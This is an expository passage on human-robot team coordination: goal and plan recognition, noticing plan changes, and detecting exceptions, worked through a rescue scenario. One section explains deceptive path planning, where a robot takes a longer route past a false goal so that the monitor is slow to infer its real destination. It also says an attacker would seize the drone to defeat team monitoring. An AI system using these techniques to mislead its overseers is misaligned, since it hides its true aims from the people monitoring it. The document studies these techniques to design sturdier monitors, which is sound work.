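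Hands and tools also block the view. In *ENIGMA-360* (2026), a set of recordings of industrial tasks, every model did better with a head camera than with a fixed one, because hand movements look small or are partly hidden from the fixed camera. The recogniser would therefore probably work better with video from the rescuer's helmet camera than from the drone, as long as it has been trained on helmet footage. Most of these recordings show people working alone. In *OpenMarcie*, a partial exception, Bello, Ray and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people, some of whom took turns on an assembly and corrected one another's work.

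### From a label to a stage of the work

A correct activity label doesn't show how far the work has got. Fant-Male and Pieters (2026) point out in *Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* that "screwing" doesn't identify the stage of a task with several screws. Similarly, "searching" applies equally to all four of R1's rooms.

One study compared five ways of inferring which stage of a task a person has reached, using recordings of people building a gear train and IKEA furniture. The simplest method moves to the next stage when three readings in a row match it. If the next stage has the same label as the current one, the method moves on once the average duration has passed. A hidden Markov model uses fixed probabilities of staying in a stage (0.7), moving to the next (0.225) or skipping to the one after that (0.075), and combines these with the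 probability that a label is wrong. Neural networks and the Markov model could do well when people did the task in similar ways, while simple logic could work better when people skipped or reordered steps. Expected durations mattered most when actions repeated and no other sensor could tell them apart.

R1's reference plan already includes durations. It allows 12 minutes to search four rooms, so a robot that has been searching for eight minutes is probably in the third room.

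### Matching actions to a library of plans

The older way to recognise a plan is to store a library of every plan a teammate might follow and find the one that best fits its actions so far. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried this with eight people and a robot arm in *Towards Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration with Robust Plan Recognition and Trajectory Prediction*. Each person assembled a desktop computer by fitting two fans and taping the cables, in any order, and the robot handed over the tools. These three jobs can be done in six orders, so the library held six plans.

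The program labels each movement, works out which object the person is reaching for, and compares the resulting sequence with the opening of each stored plan. The comparison can stretch or compress time, so a slow worker's sequence can still match. The program gives a plan a lower probability the more the sequence differs from it.

Movement labels were right 70% to 88% of the time, depending on the person, but the inferred plan was right 90% to 98% of the time. In simulation, plan accuracy stayed above 85% even when only 30% of the labels were right. The six plans differ so much that a few wrong labels rarely make one look like another. The scoring was also lenient early on, counting any plan that still fitted as correct. Knowing the plan let the robot fetch tools in advance, which cut the average assembly time from 90 seconds to 65.

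A library for R1 might hold the plans "search the rooms in order", "search them in reverse" and "return to the entrance". It could also include habits that make no sense on a map. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to define every plan beforehand, which gets hard when the task is complicated. A library for this search probably wouldn't include leaving through a side door.

### Working out what each goal would cost

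Ramírez and Geffner showed in 2009 and 2010 how to recognise a teammate's goal without a plan library. The observer needs a list of possible goals, a map or other model of what the teammate can do, and a planner, a program that finds the way to reach a goal with the least effort. For each goal, the observer uses the planner to work out how much effort the observed behaviour has added beyond the minimum needed. If the behaviour would have wasted a lot of effort in reaching a goal, the teammate probably doesn't want that goal.

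A simple form of the rule is

probability of a goal ∝ prior × exp(−*b* × extra cost),

where the prior is the goal's probability before anyone sees the path, and *b* sets how strictly the observer expects cheap routes. The extra cost is the distance travelled so far, plus the shortest remaining distance to the goal, minus the shortest distance from the start. Dividing each result by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

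Suppose a passage behind the side door leads to three places. A turning after 1 metre leads to Room A, 4 metres further on. A turning after 3.5 metres leads to a store that the operator has closed to robots, 8.5 metres further on. The charger is at the end of the passage, 10 metres from the door. The operator thinks R1 is following a voice from Room A, so she gives Room A a prior of 0.6, the charger 0.3 and the store 0.1.

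R1 has now driven 4 metres straight ahead. If it wanted Room A, it has overshot the turning by 3 metres and must drive them back, an extra cost of 6. If it wanted the store, it has overshot by half a metre, an extra cost of 1. For the charger it has wasted nothing. With *b* at 0.5:

| Goal | Prior | Extra cost | Prior × exp(−0.5 × extra cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.030 | 0.076 |
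| Charger | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.768 |
| Closed store | 0.1 | 1 | 0.061 | 0.155 |

Four metres of driving have overturned the operator's first guess. How far they should do so depends on numbers that she has to choose.

| Setting | Room A | Charger | Closed store |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0, so the path counts for nothing | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| *b* = 0.1 | 0.457 | 0.417 | 0.126 |
| *b* = 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.768 | 0.155 |
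| *b* = 2 | 0.000 | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| *b* = 0.5, equal priors | 0.030 | 0.604 | 0.366 |
| *b* = 0.5, battery full (priors 0.85, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.277 | 0.327 | 0.396 |

With *b* at 0.5, each wasted metre multiplies a goal's weight by about 0.61. A robot that often swerves round rubble needs a lower *b*, which the team can estimate from R1's ordinary runs. The last row matters because, if the operator knows that R1's battery is full, the charger becomes an unlikely goal and the same four metres make the closed store the most likely explanation.

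In *Coordination in Human-Robot Teams Using Mental Modeling and Plan Recognition*, Talamadupula, Briggs and colleagues use Ramírez and Geffner's own curve, 1/(1 + exp(*b* × extra cost)), instead of the plain exponential. With the extra costs above, it gives 0.132, 0.694 and 0.175, so the order stays the same but the result is slightly less certain.

Masters and Sardina reduced the computation needed for movement on a map. According to *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019), they take the shortest distance from the current position to each goal and subtract the shortest distance from the start to that goal. For R1 these differences are 2, −4 and −3. Each is 4 less than the extra cost in the table, because R1 has driven 4 metres whichever goal it has. Under the exponential rule, that shared amount cancels out and the probabilities don't change. The drone therefore needs only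 R1's starting point and latest position, not the path between them, and a program can work out the map distances before the search begins.

The observer must use the costs as the teammate sees them, which may differ from its own. Talamadupula and colleagues illustrate this with a rescue scenario that they tried on a real robot. A commander is going to treat casualties in room 5, and the robot has to fetch a medical kit without taking the one the commander wants. If somebody has just put a new kit in room 4 and told only the robot, the commander will probably walk to the old one at the far end of the hallway. The robot predicts this by running its planner on what the commander believes. Similarly, if R1 has found a passage blocked but the operator's map still shows it open, R1's sensible detour will look to the operator like evidence for the wrong goal.

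The method also assumes that the teammate is reasonably efficient. If the teammate has an inefficient habit, the cost rule would count it as evidence against the true goal, whereas a library can store the habit. But the cost rule can handle a route nobody has seen before, so it suits a damaged building better.

### When the true goal is not on the list

If the operator had left the store off her list, the rule would have given the charger 0.91 and Room A 0.09. She would have been very confident in the wrong answer if the robot was heading for the store. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1, even when none of the goals fits well. If R1 wanders about until the extra costs are 10, 8 and 9, the rule still ranks the charger as most likely, at 0.52, although no listed goal explains the path.

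The operator should therefore look at the extra costs themselves and, if even the lowest is high, take it as a sign that something is missing. Masters and Sardina's shortcut hides this sign because it leaves out the distance already travelled, so the monitor should store that distance separately.

Another safeguard is to list "something else" as a goal, with a small prior and a fixed extra cost. With a prior of 0.05 and an extra cost of 4, this goal gets a probability of 2% in the original example and 40% when R1 wanders. The designer has to choose both numbers, and the entry doesn't identify R1's actual goal, but it keeps the monitor from assigning unwarranted certainty to one of the other goals.

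### Recognising the plan of a whole team

R1's detour may be part of a joint activity. If the rescuer is also heading for Room A, they may have agreed to go there together. The computation needed to work this out grows quickly with the number of team members considered. If each member has three possible goals, there are three explanations for R1 alone, 27 for the three machines together and 243 for the full team of five, not counting the different ways members could be working together.

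*Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) reviews seven methods for recognising a team's plan. Some of the methods that use a library of stored plans record the team's actions in a grid, with a column for each member and a row for each moment. They then look for a set of stored plans that covers every entry exactly once, which also shows how the team has split into smaller groups. Planner-based methods assign members to goals and compare how much effort the resulting plans would take. These methods adapt better to new situations, but two of the three ran out of time more often as the number of members and possible actions grew.

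Only one of the seven methods works while the team is still acting. The others need the whole record, so they could help an investigator afterwards but not an operator during the task. Messages are an easier source of evidence. Rieffer-Champlin mentions earlier work by Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe in which a program tracked a team's progress from its communications alone. This would suit a team whose members announce their steps, but it would fail if a member announced steps it hadn't taken.

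### Choosing when to look and what to ask

The observing drone could take time from its own search to look for evidence, rather than rely on whatever arrives. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, studied this trade-off in simulation. In one test, a teammate walks along a corridor of 21 doors towards one that the observer must open remotely. The observer earns 10 points for each step of its own work and loses 2 for each look. It gains 100 for opening the right door at the right time and loses 100 for a mistake.

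A program that planned its own work together with when to observe its teammate averaged 205 points. One that ignored the teammate averaged 157, and one that did no work of its own averaged 68. Observing the teammate constantly, without penalty, would have raised the score only to 223. The best strategy was to work first, because early observations reveal little, and to observe the teammate once its actions had likely revealed its goal.

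The passage behind the side door works the same way. A drone that sees R1 in the first metre learns nothing about which goal R1 has, since all three still share the route. It can tell them apart by looking just beyond the second turning. But the full calculation doesn't scale well. Amato and Baisero's solver failed on versions of their problem with more than 6,000 possible situations. Three goals and 100 positions each for R1 and the drone already make 30,000. A simple rule, such as looking just after each fork, is more realistic.

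The operator can also ask R1 what it is doing. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) count asking a person a direct question as a form of sensing, but warn that constant requests for information add to that person's mental load. Questions don't burden R1 in this way, but its answer is only a self-report, so the operator learns more from a question whose answer she can test. If R1 replies "charger", for example, she can check whether it stops at the 10-metre mark and its battery begins to charge.

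An observer that acts changes what it observes. *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) presented a program that inferred which word a person had in mind and helped them spell it by stacking lettered blocks. When the program helped too early, it sometimes guessed the wrong word, and the blocks it misplaced then made its later guesses less reliable. When it waited too long, its help was of little use. Some players began choosing moves that the program could interpret. This was a conference demonstration with about fifteen visitors, not an experiment, but the same problem could also arise in a corridor. If the drone hovers in R1's way, R1 will go round it, and the detour will count as evidence about R1's goal.

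### What language models add

Large language models contain much general information about the goals people and machines tend to have, so they might recognise goals without a hand-built library. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of the actions taken. They compared the models with a program that works out which actions each goal makes unavoidable, then counts how many of those have occurred. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

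| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions seen | Accuracy with all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unavoidable actions | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS seems to come out ahead when there is little evidence, but partly because it named more goals, 4.9 on average against 1.3 for the counting program. This lowered its precision (28% against 39%). GPT-4o did hardly any better when it saw the whole plan. It seems to have relied on what was plausible from the start, which is a serious flaw when a teammate does something unexpected.

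The models' explanations often did not match their scores, and the models gave less attention to goals in the middle of the list. A user could shuffle the list and repeat the question to check whether the answer changes. The prompt also required scores before reasoning, and Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the reverse order would help. Stronger models have since appeared, so the percentages will soon be out of date, but speed may matter for longer. The counting program took about three seconds per problem, while GPT-OSS took about two minutes on the researchers' own hardware, and R1 would be out of the passage by then.

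Video adds a further delay. In the angle-grinder recordings, Wen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the order of completed steps more accurately than the specialised models did. However, it took 19 seconds on average to register a completed step, compared with 8 seconds for the fastest specialised model.

A language model is probably most useful here for supplying the parts of the cost rule that a planner can't. It could read the radio traffic, suggest that R1 may have heard a voice or run low on power, and propose goals that the operator forgot to list. The planner can then do the arithmetic, which is fast and easy to check.

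### Routes that hide the goal

Everything so far assumes that R1 isn't trying to mislead anyone. An attacker who controls R1 can use the same rule to choose a route that produces the wrong answer. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) bases its deceptive planner on this kind of model, in which the observer expects a roughly optimal path to each goal.

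Suppose R1 wants the closed store, and a back passage of 4 metres joins the store to the charger. (The earlier figures still hold, because turning back was the shorter way to the store.) The direct route is 12 metres long and the route past the charger is 14. With the original priors and *b* at 0.5, the observer sees this on the longer route:

| Distance driven | Position | Charger | Closed store |
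|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | Just past the turning to the store | 0.768 | 0.155 |
| 10 metres | At the charger | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 12 metres | Halfway along the back passage | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 13 metres | One metre from the store | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| 14 metres | At the store | 0.130 | 0.870 |

On the direct route, the store would have become the most likely goal after 4.6 metres, leaving the operator the last 7.4 metres of R1's journey to react. The route past the charger is 2 metres longer but conceals R1's goal for more of the journey, because the store becomes the most likely goal only after 12.1 metres, with 1.9 metres to go.

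Masters and Sardina studied such routes in their 2017 work on deceptive path planning. They define the last deceptive point as the last place on a path where the observer still fails to identify the true goal, and they rank paths by how late this point comes. In this example, it comes 38% of the way along the direct route and 86% of the way along the other. Masters and Sardina also distinguish showing a false goal, as R1 does with the charger, from hiding the true goal by keeping to paths that suit several goals equally well.

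In 2014, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had applied the idea to a robot arm by reversing the aim of legible motion. They first studied how people would mislead an onlooker about which object they were reaching for, then generated similar movements for the robot. The arm can exaggerate a reach towards the wrong object, alternate between the two objects, or stay midway between them for as long as possible. A rescuer watching R1 approach two doors could face any of these strategies.

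Several remedies help, but none is complete. Masters and Sardina later extended their recogniser to agents that behave irrationally, according to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020). Such a recogniser can give less weight to the path when a teammate's movements stop making sense. That helps against a robot that zigzags, but not during the first 10 metres of R1's drive to the charger, when its movements still make sense.

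The observer can also include the deceptive route in its list of possible plans. If the operator splits the store's prior equally between the direct route and the route past the charger, the store's probability when R1 reaches the charger rises from 0.11 to 0.19. The store then becomes the most probable destination 2.5 metres before R1 arrives, only 0.6 metres earlier than without the split. An observer that has caught R1 taking the deceptive route once can raise that route's prior further, but the deceiver may adapt as well. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, to plan deceptive paths against an observer that learns from repeated encounters.

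Blocking the back passage works better than changing the formula. R1 can still pretend to visit the charger, but it must then drive back to the turning, which adds 13 metres to its route instead of 2. The store becomes the top-ranked goal with 7.4 metres left, as early as on the direct route. If nobody can block the passage, the operator can send the drone to watch it, since a robot that is really going to the charger has no reason to enter.

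## Noticing that a teammate has changed its plan

An honest teammate may change its goal on the way, whereas a robot that drives past the charger to hide its interest in the store has the same goal throughout. Teammates have a duty to announce the change, but R1 may have lost its radio link, and the rescuer may be too busy to speak. The observer then has to notice the change from behaviour alone.

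### Why old evidence delays recognition

The cost-based rule is slow to detect a switch because it scores the whole journey. Suppose R1 starts in the middle of a corridor, with an unsearched room 15 metres to the east and the stairs 15 metres to the west. It drives 10 metres east, then turns round and heads for the stairs. After it has come back 2 metres, a person watching would suspect a new goal. With equal priors and *b* at 0.5, the rule gives the stairs a probability of 0.03%.

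The drive east counts as 20 wasted metres if R1's goal was the stairs, 10 out and 10 back, while the 2 metres west count as only 4 if its goal was the room. The two goals become equally likely only when R1 is back where it started, so the further R1 gets towards the old goal, the longer the rule takes to detect the new one.

Failing to notice that a teammate has abandoned a plan is a bigger problem on long missions. *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, a patent application, warns that a recogniser unable to detect abandonment keeps accumulating open plans that nobody intends to finish.

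### Forgetting old steps and allowing for switches

The simplest remedy is for the observer to ignore older movements. If it restarts the calculation from R1's position 4 metres ago, the stairs become a more likely goal than the room after 2 metres of backtracking instead of 10. However, R1 will then also seem to be heading for the stairs whenever it backs up more than 2 metres to get round rubble. Freedman and colleagues' block-stacking program reconsidered a player's goal after any move it hadn't predicted, but they leave open how a long-running system should trim its record to what is still relevant.

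The observer can instead keep all the evidence but allow for a small chance of a plan change at every step. Suppose a monitor labels R1's latest movement every ten seconds as on-plan or off-plan. While the plan stands, 5% of steps are off-plan, perhaps because of debris. After a change, 50% are off-plan, since the new route may partly coincide with the old one. If the monitor allows a 1% chance of a change per step, then after a long run of on-plan steps, one off-plan step raises the probability of a changed plan to 18%, and a second raises it to 70%. A monitor that began at even odds and did not allow for changes would calculate a probability of 0.03% after 20 on-plan steps and two off-plan ones.

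The designer has to choose the 1% figure, which implies a change of plan about every 17 minutes. That may be reasonable in a collapsing building but is too frequent for a warehouse.

### Steps that no longer serve the goal

The team often needs to know that R1 has dropped the corridor search before it needs to know what R1 is doing instead. In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) called detecting abandoned goals an open problem and implemented a solution that revises a probabilistic model of the agent's goals. Their method uses a plan library and estimates the probability that the observed actions contribute to the goal.

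A run of steps that don't advance the search is also evidence that R1 has abandoned it. If half of R1's steps normally advance the search, there is a 3% chance of seeing five in a row that don't while R1 is still searching. If R1 is doing several jobs at once and only one step in ten advances the search, that chance rises to 59%, so the same five steps are very weak evidence.

*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) removed the need for a library. It deals with commitments, in which one agent has promised another to achieve a goal. The monitor needs only that goal and a model of the possible actions. After each action, it estimates how far away the goal is. It counts the action as wasted if the distance has grown and the action wasn't among those it expected next.

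The expected actions come from landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. If a truck and a plane have to move a box to another city, the box must at some point be at the first airport and later inside the plane. If the truck loads the box and then unloads it in the same place, the unloading leaves the goal further away and brings no landmark closer.

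The agent waiting for the result sets a tolerance, the share of wasted steps it will accept. In one example, a plane wastes two of nine steps. A tolerance of 30% allows 2.7 wasted steps, so the monitor classifies the plane as still committed. With no tolerance, the monitor reports that a truck has abandoned its delivery after two wasted steps, even though its next step takes it to the right place. The monitor can also report abandonment if it detects that an irreversible step has made the goal impossible.

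Pereira and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated planning domains. Using both signs together mattered a great deal in some of them, including one in which drivers and trucks deliver packages:

| Test for a wasted step | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action not among those expected from landmarks | 19% | 73% |
| Estimated distance to the goal has grown | 47% | 94% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

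The monitor made no mistakes in detecting abandoned commitments in three of the eight domains at any tolerance. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it caught every abandoned goal when it allowed no wasted steps, with a precision of 83%. With some tolerance, precision rose to 100% but the detection rate fell to 60%. Each figure is based on only ten problems, so one or two cases could account for much of the difference. The method also did poorly in a satellite domain, where its distance estimates often did not reflect a deviation.

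In all these tests the observer saw every action, whereas the drone sees R1 only occasionally. Landmarks can still help if the operator gives them deadlines. R1 has to enter each of the four rooms to search them, and its plan allows about three minutes per room, so the drone or R2 only has to check whether R1 reached each room on time. Checking deadlines takes far fewer sightings but detects changes slowly. If R1 leaves just after entering room 3, its teammates won't notice until it fails to appear in room 4 about three minutes later.

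### A running score for off-plan steps

When the observer can label most steps, a cumulative-sum test reacts faster and has to store only one number. Each step changes the score by

ln(probability of the step if the plan has changed ÷ its probability if the plan stands).

With the probabilities used above, an off-plan step changes the score by ln(0.5/0.05) = +2.30, and an on-plan step changes it by ln(0.5/0.95) = −0.64. The score never falls below zero, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.

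| Steps | Score after each step | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 2.30, 4.60 | Yes |
| Off, on, off | 2.30, 1.66, 3.96 | No |
| Off, on, off, off | 2.30, 1.66, 3.96, 6.26 | Yes |
| Off, on, on, on, on | 2.30, 1.66, 1.02, 0.38, 0 | No |

The floor at zero stops old evidence from piling up. Without it, 20 on-plan steps would lower the score to −12.8, and R1 would have to take eight off-plan steps in a row to set off the alarm.

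A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The figures below assume that each step is independent of the last and that the score is zero when the plan changes. At one step every ten seconds, a 20-minute search has 120 steps.

| Alarm level | Average steps between false alarms | Searches with a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | Nearly all | 2 steps (20 seconds) |
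| 4 | 340 | About 30% | 5.2 steps (52 seconds) |
| 6 | 2,200 | About 5% | 7.3 steps (73 seconds) |

Raising the level from 4 to 6 removes most of the false alarms but adds about 20 seconds of delay. This seems worthwhile, though the delay matters if the rescuer is already at the door.

Real steps aren't independent, however. Driving round a fallen beam might take 30 seconds, which would produce three off-plan steps in a row and trigger a false alarm even at level 6. The monitor should therefore count any detour the reference plan permits as on-plan, and the designer should check the false alarm rate on recordings of ordinary searches.

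People also stray from their plans much more than 5% of the time. In *Session Analysis using Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Gal and Tolpin (2017) studied customers using a financial company's website. An average session had about 80 recorded entries, and fewer than four remained after the researchers removed irrelevant pages and repeats. If 30% of the rescuer's steps look off-plan when the plan hasn't changed, each off-plan step adds only 0.51 to the score, so it takes eight in a row to reach 4.

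### A new plan, a lapse of memory or a different belief

An alarm from this test means that the teammate's behaviour no longer fits the plan, but it doesn't show why. The teammate may have replanned sensibly around a blocked door, forgotten an instruction, or acted on a different belief about the building.

Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, built a robot that looks for the cause when a person does something unexpected. It runs several simulations of how that person might be thinking. In some, the person has different knowledge. In others, the knowledge is the same but the person can choose another course of action. The robot then picks the simulation that best explains the behaviour.

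In a patrol scenario, a person and a robot have orders to go to the south area next, but then receive new orders to go west. The person finishes the current area and heads south. The robot works out that she would do this if she remembered only the old orders, so it reminds her of the change.

Trafton's *ACT-R/E*, which describes the software behind these simulations, reports the results of the test. Thirty-five people watched videos of three robots responding to four such surprises. They rated the simulating robot 6.24 out of 7 for intelligence, compared with 5.00 for a robot that only pointed out each discrepancy and 2.81 for one that followed the person without comment. The robots ranked in the same order for naturalness. This is evidence that people like the behaviour, but the study didn't measure how often the robot would identify the right cause outside a scripted scene.

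A related experiment is better evidence on forgetting because the researchers checked the robot's diagnosis. People retold a memorised story to a robot and were interrupted by another task. The robot used a model of memory to predict who had lost their place. Among the 11 people it could prompt, it helped everyone who seemed to need it, with few false alarms. Among 11 others whom it didn't prompt, it would have helped over 70% of those who needed it and nobody who didn't. The groups were small, and retelling a story is simpler than carrying out a search.

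A search team can make a rougher version of the same comparison from its logs. If the rescuer takes an unexpected route, R2 can run its planner on the current map, on the map she last received and on the previous version of the plan. If her route makes sense only on the old map, she probably has an outdated belief. If it fits the old plan, R2 can check whether she acknowledged the new one, which helps to tell whether she forgot it or never received it. If her route makes sense only given a blockage that her helmet camera has just shown, she has probably replanned sensibly. If none of these fits, R2 should keep "something else" as the explanation.

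### Pike and planned choices

Some changes need no diagnosis because the plan already provides for them. *Concurrent Plan Recognition and Execution for Human-Robot Teams* (Levine and Williams, 2014) introduced Pike, a program that carries out a shared plan containing choices for both the person and the robot. Before the task starts, Pike works out which actions supply what later actions need, and so which combinations of choices can succeed. During the task, it rules out combinations as people act and conditions change.

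In their example, Alice has seven minutes to make breakfast. Juice needs a glass, so if she picks up a mug, she must be making coffee, and the robot fetches the coffee grounds. She doesn't have time for both coffee and a toasted bagel, so she must also be having cereal, and the robot will bring milk. If she takes a glass instead, she still has time for a bagel, but if the toaster then breaks, Pike rules out the bagel.

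Levine and Williams demonstrated the drinks part with a robot arm and a camera system that tracked the objects. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) added a demonstration in which a robot helps assemble part of an aircraft wing. The robot fetches a fastener if the person picks up pliers, and the pliers if the person picks up a fastener.

They also compared Pike, on 2,000 simulated problems, with a program that guessed all the person's choices in advance and replanned when a guess proved wrong. Pike never had to replan and finished 13.4% faster on average. Most of the gain came from avoiding recovery actions, such as putting down the wrong item. If those actions had taken no time, the gain would have been 2.2%. Every choice by the simulated person had exactly one correct response, so Pike was certain never to need to replan. The experiment shows the time lost by committing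 to a guess too early, but it doesn't test how well Pike copes with a confused person.

Pike assumes that people are rational and don't knowingly make choices that can't work together. If south and west were both options in the patrol plan, Pike would probably treat the forgetful person's turn south as a choice and adapt to it. If south wasn't an option, Pike would detect immediately that the plan had failed but wouldn't be able to repair it.

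### Asking, adapting or alerting

A robot can adapt without asking when the plan lists the change and the change is easy to undo. For example, if R1 searches room 4 before room 3, R2 can adjust its own route. R2 should ask before taking over R1's remaining rooms, because it would waste several minutes if R1 had only made a detour. R2 can question R1 freely, but questions add to a person's mental load, so it should question a person only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

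Anyone who could be harmed by relying on the old plan should be alerted before the teammate explains the change. When R1 leaves its corridor, the operator should immediately tell the rescuer not to enter rooms R1 hasn't finished searching, then ask R1 why it left. If R1 has dropped the search, the operator can remind it or give the rooms to R2, two of the responses Pereira and colleagues suggest for a broken commitment.

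If the rescuer herself goes the wrong way and is in no immediate danger, a reminder that includes the likely cause can also prompt her to explain her choice. R2 might say, "The orders changed to west at minute six." This corrects her if she had forgotten the change. If she went south because the western stairs had collapsed, she can say so, and the operator can issue a new version of the plan.

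## Detecting exceptions

If the western stairs have collapsed, the rescuer's turn south is a sensible plan change. The collapse is an exception, and whoever heads west next needs to know about it. Nobody can list every exception in advance, but most show up in one of five ways, and each way needs a different detector.

| Exception | Detector | Example | What the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
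| A broken component | Physical model of the robot | R1's wheels and laser disagree about its speed | Faults that distort every reading in the same way |
| An action without its expected effect | Check on action effects | R1 pushes a door and the door stays shut | Side effects that nobody thought to list |
| Stalled progress | Progress timer | R1 drives back and forth between two blocked doors | Work that finishes on time but badly |
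| An unfamiliar situation | Novelty score | Smoke fills the corridor | Failures that look ordinary |
| Teammates whose plans no longer fit together | Comparison between teammates | R1 heads for the exit while R2 waits for it at the stairs | Mistakes that the whole team shares |

One event can set off several detectors. If the floor sags under R1, the novelty score may jump at once, a few seconds later R1's next movement will have no effect, and some minutes after that it will be late finishing the room. The operator shouldn't count these alarms as three independent pieces of evidence, but their order helps her work out what happened.

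### Broken components and actions without effect

A physical model predicts each of R1's sensor readings from its commands and its other readings. A large gap between the prediction and the reading suggests a fault. Suppose R1 estimates its speed separately from its wheels, laser and camera, and in ordinary driving any two estimates differ by about 0.04 metres per second. The wheels now give 0.50, the laser 0.12 and the camera 0.49. The laser estimate differs from both others by more than nine times the usual amount, so dust is probably blocking the laser. If the camera also gave 0.12, only the wheel estimate would differ, and the wheels would probably be slipping.

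This reasoning fails if dust covers both the laser and the camera, because two bad sensors can then outvote a good one. A fourth reading that dust doesn't affect, such as motor current, makes that mistake less likely.

A robot can check the effects of its actions by comparing the world after each step with the result the step should have produced. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson gave the robot Shakey such a check in the early 1970s. Shakey's program kept a table of the facts the rest of the plan depended on and looked for the latest step whose conditions all held. Shakey could therefore repeat a push that had failed, or skip to a later step if somebody had already moved the box.

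The check needs a sensor that measures the action's effect. R1's software may record "door opened" only because R1 has finished pushing, whereas the laser can show whether there is now a gap.

### Stalled progress

A progress timer should track completed steps rather than movement, because a robot driving back and forth between two blocked doors is moving but making no progress. The simplest timer raises an alert only if the task is unfinished at its deadline. R1 has until minute 14 to search its four rooms, so if it got stuck in room 3 at minute 8, this timer would not raise an alert for another six minutes.

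Members of a panel at the National Academies workshop suggested that a robot should keep estimating its plan's chance of success and call a person when the estimate falls below a threshold. Suppose each room takes three minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute, and R1 has just finished its second room at minute 8. It needs about six minutes for the two remaining rooms and has six minutes until its deadline, so its chance of finishing on time is 50%. If R1 hasn't finished another room by minute 10, and the estimate still allows the full time for both rooms, the chance falls to 8%. With a threshold of 10%, R1 would therefore call a person about four minutes before the deadline.

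The panel warned that good predictors are hard to design because people do the same task in many ways. The rescuer might quickly check every room and then go back to two of them, which would look like a stall on a timer set for finishing one room after another. A simpler timer that tracks movement suits her better. Firefighters already carry devices that sound an alarm after about 30 seconds without movement, and R2 could apply the same rule to her motion sensor. The timer doesn't show why she has stopped, so R2 should ask her over the radio first.

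### Teammates whose plans no longer fit together

A robot can be working properly and still follow the wrong plan. Kaminka and Tambe's *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000) describes agents that find such mistakes by comparing themselves with their teammates. Each agent infers its teammates' plan from their behaviour, then checks whether it matches its own. For example, a simulated helicopter pilot that missed the landmark where its company was meant to land could detect the error because the others had landed, even though its own instruments showed nothing wrong.

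Disagreements are hard to detect because behaviour often fits more than one plan. Suppose the operator orders everyone out because of a gas leak, and R1 misses the message. R1 and R2 drive along corridors whether they are searching or leaving, so a central monitor can't tell for certain that they disagree. The monitor will miss some disagreements if it raises an alarm only when no shared plan could explain everyone's behaviour, but it will raise many false alarms if it reacts whenever a disagreement is possible.

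Kaminka and Tambe showed that a team can avoid this trade-off by distributing the monitoring. Each member knows its own plan for certain and only has to watch key teammates, whose behaviour looks different under each plan. The drone is a key teammate because it hovers in the hall during a search and lands at the entrance during an evacuation. When it lands, R1 sees that this doesn't fit a search. If the drone had missed the message instead, R1 and R2 would both see it still hovering. If the team disagrees about whether to search or leave, the drone can be on only one side, so a teammate on the other side will notice.

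The guarantee depends on everyone being able to see the drone and interpret its behaviour correctly, which is a strong assumption in a damaged building. This dependence also gives an attacker a good reason to take over the drone first.

Once a member finds a mismatch, the team has to repair the plan. The National Academies panel proposed treating the repair as a diagnosis, in which a program looks for conflicts to resolve or constraints to remove. For example, if R1 and R2 need the same narrow doorway at minute 12, the program could delay R2 by two minutes.

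### Robots that run on learned policies

Many newer robots have no written steps for a monitor to check. They run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and other readings into movements. Developers usually train it on human demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. The policy can fail whenever its inputs are unlike its training data, and often nobody can predict what the failure will look like. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple task in which a robot has to put a square block on a peg. On different attempts, the same policy dropped the block early, dropped it late, set it down tilted or never picked it up.

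Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, divide such failures into two kinds, and their monitor, Sentinel, has a detector for each. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing what it is about to do. In a progress failure, it behaves steadily but makes no progress or does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place.

Sentinel detects erratic failures by checking whether a policy's successive predictions agree where they overlap. Suppose R1's policy predicts ten steps, carries out five and then predicts ten more. Five steps appear in both predictions, and the two versions should roughly agree in a healthy run. But the policy may have two good ways round a pile of rubble and pick between them at random, so single samples can differ even when nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore draws many samples each time, measures how far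 the two sets differ, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

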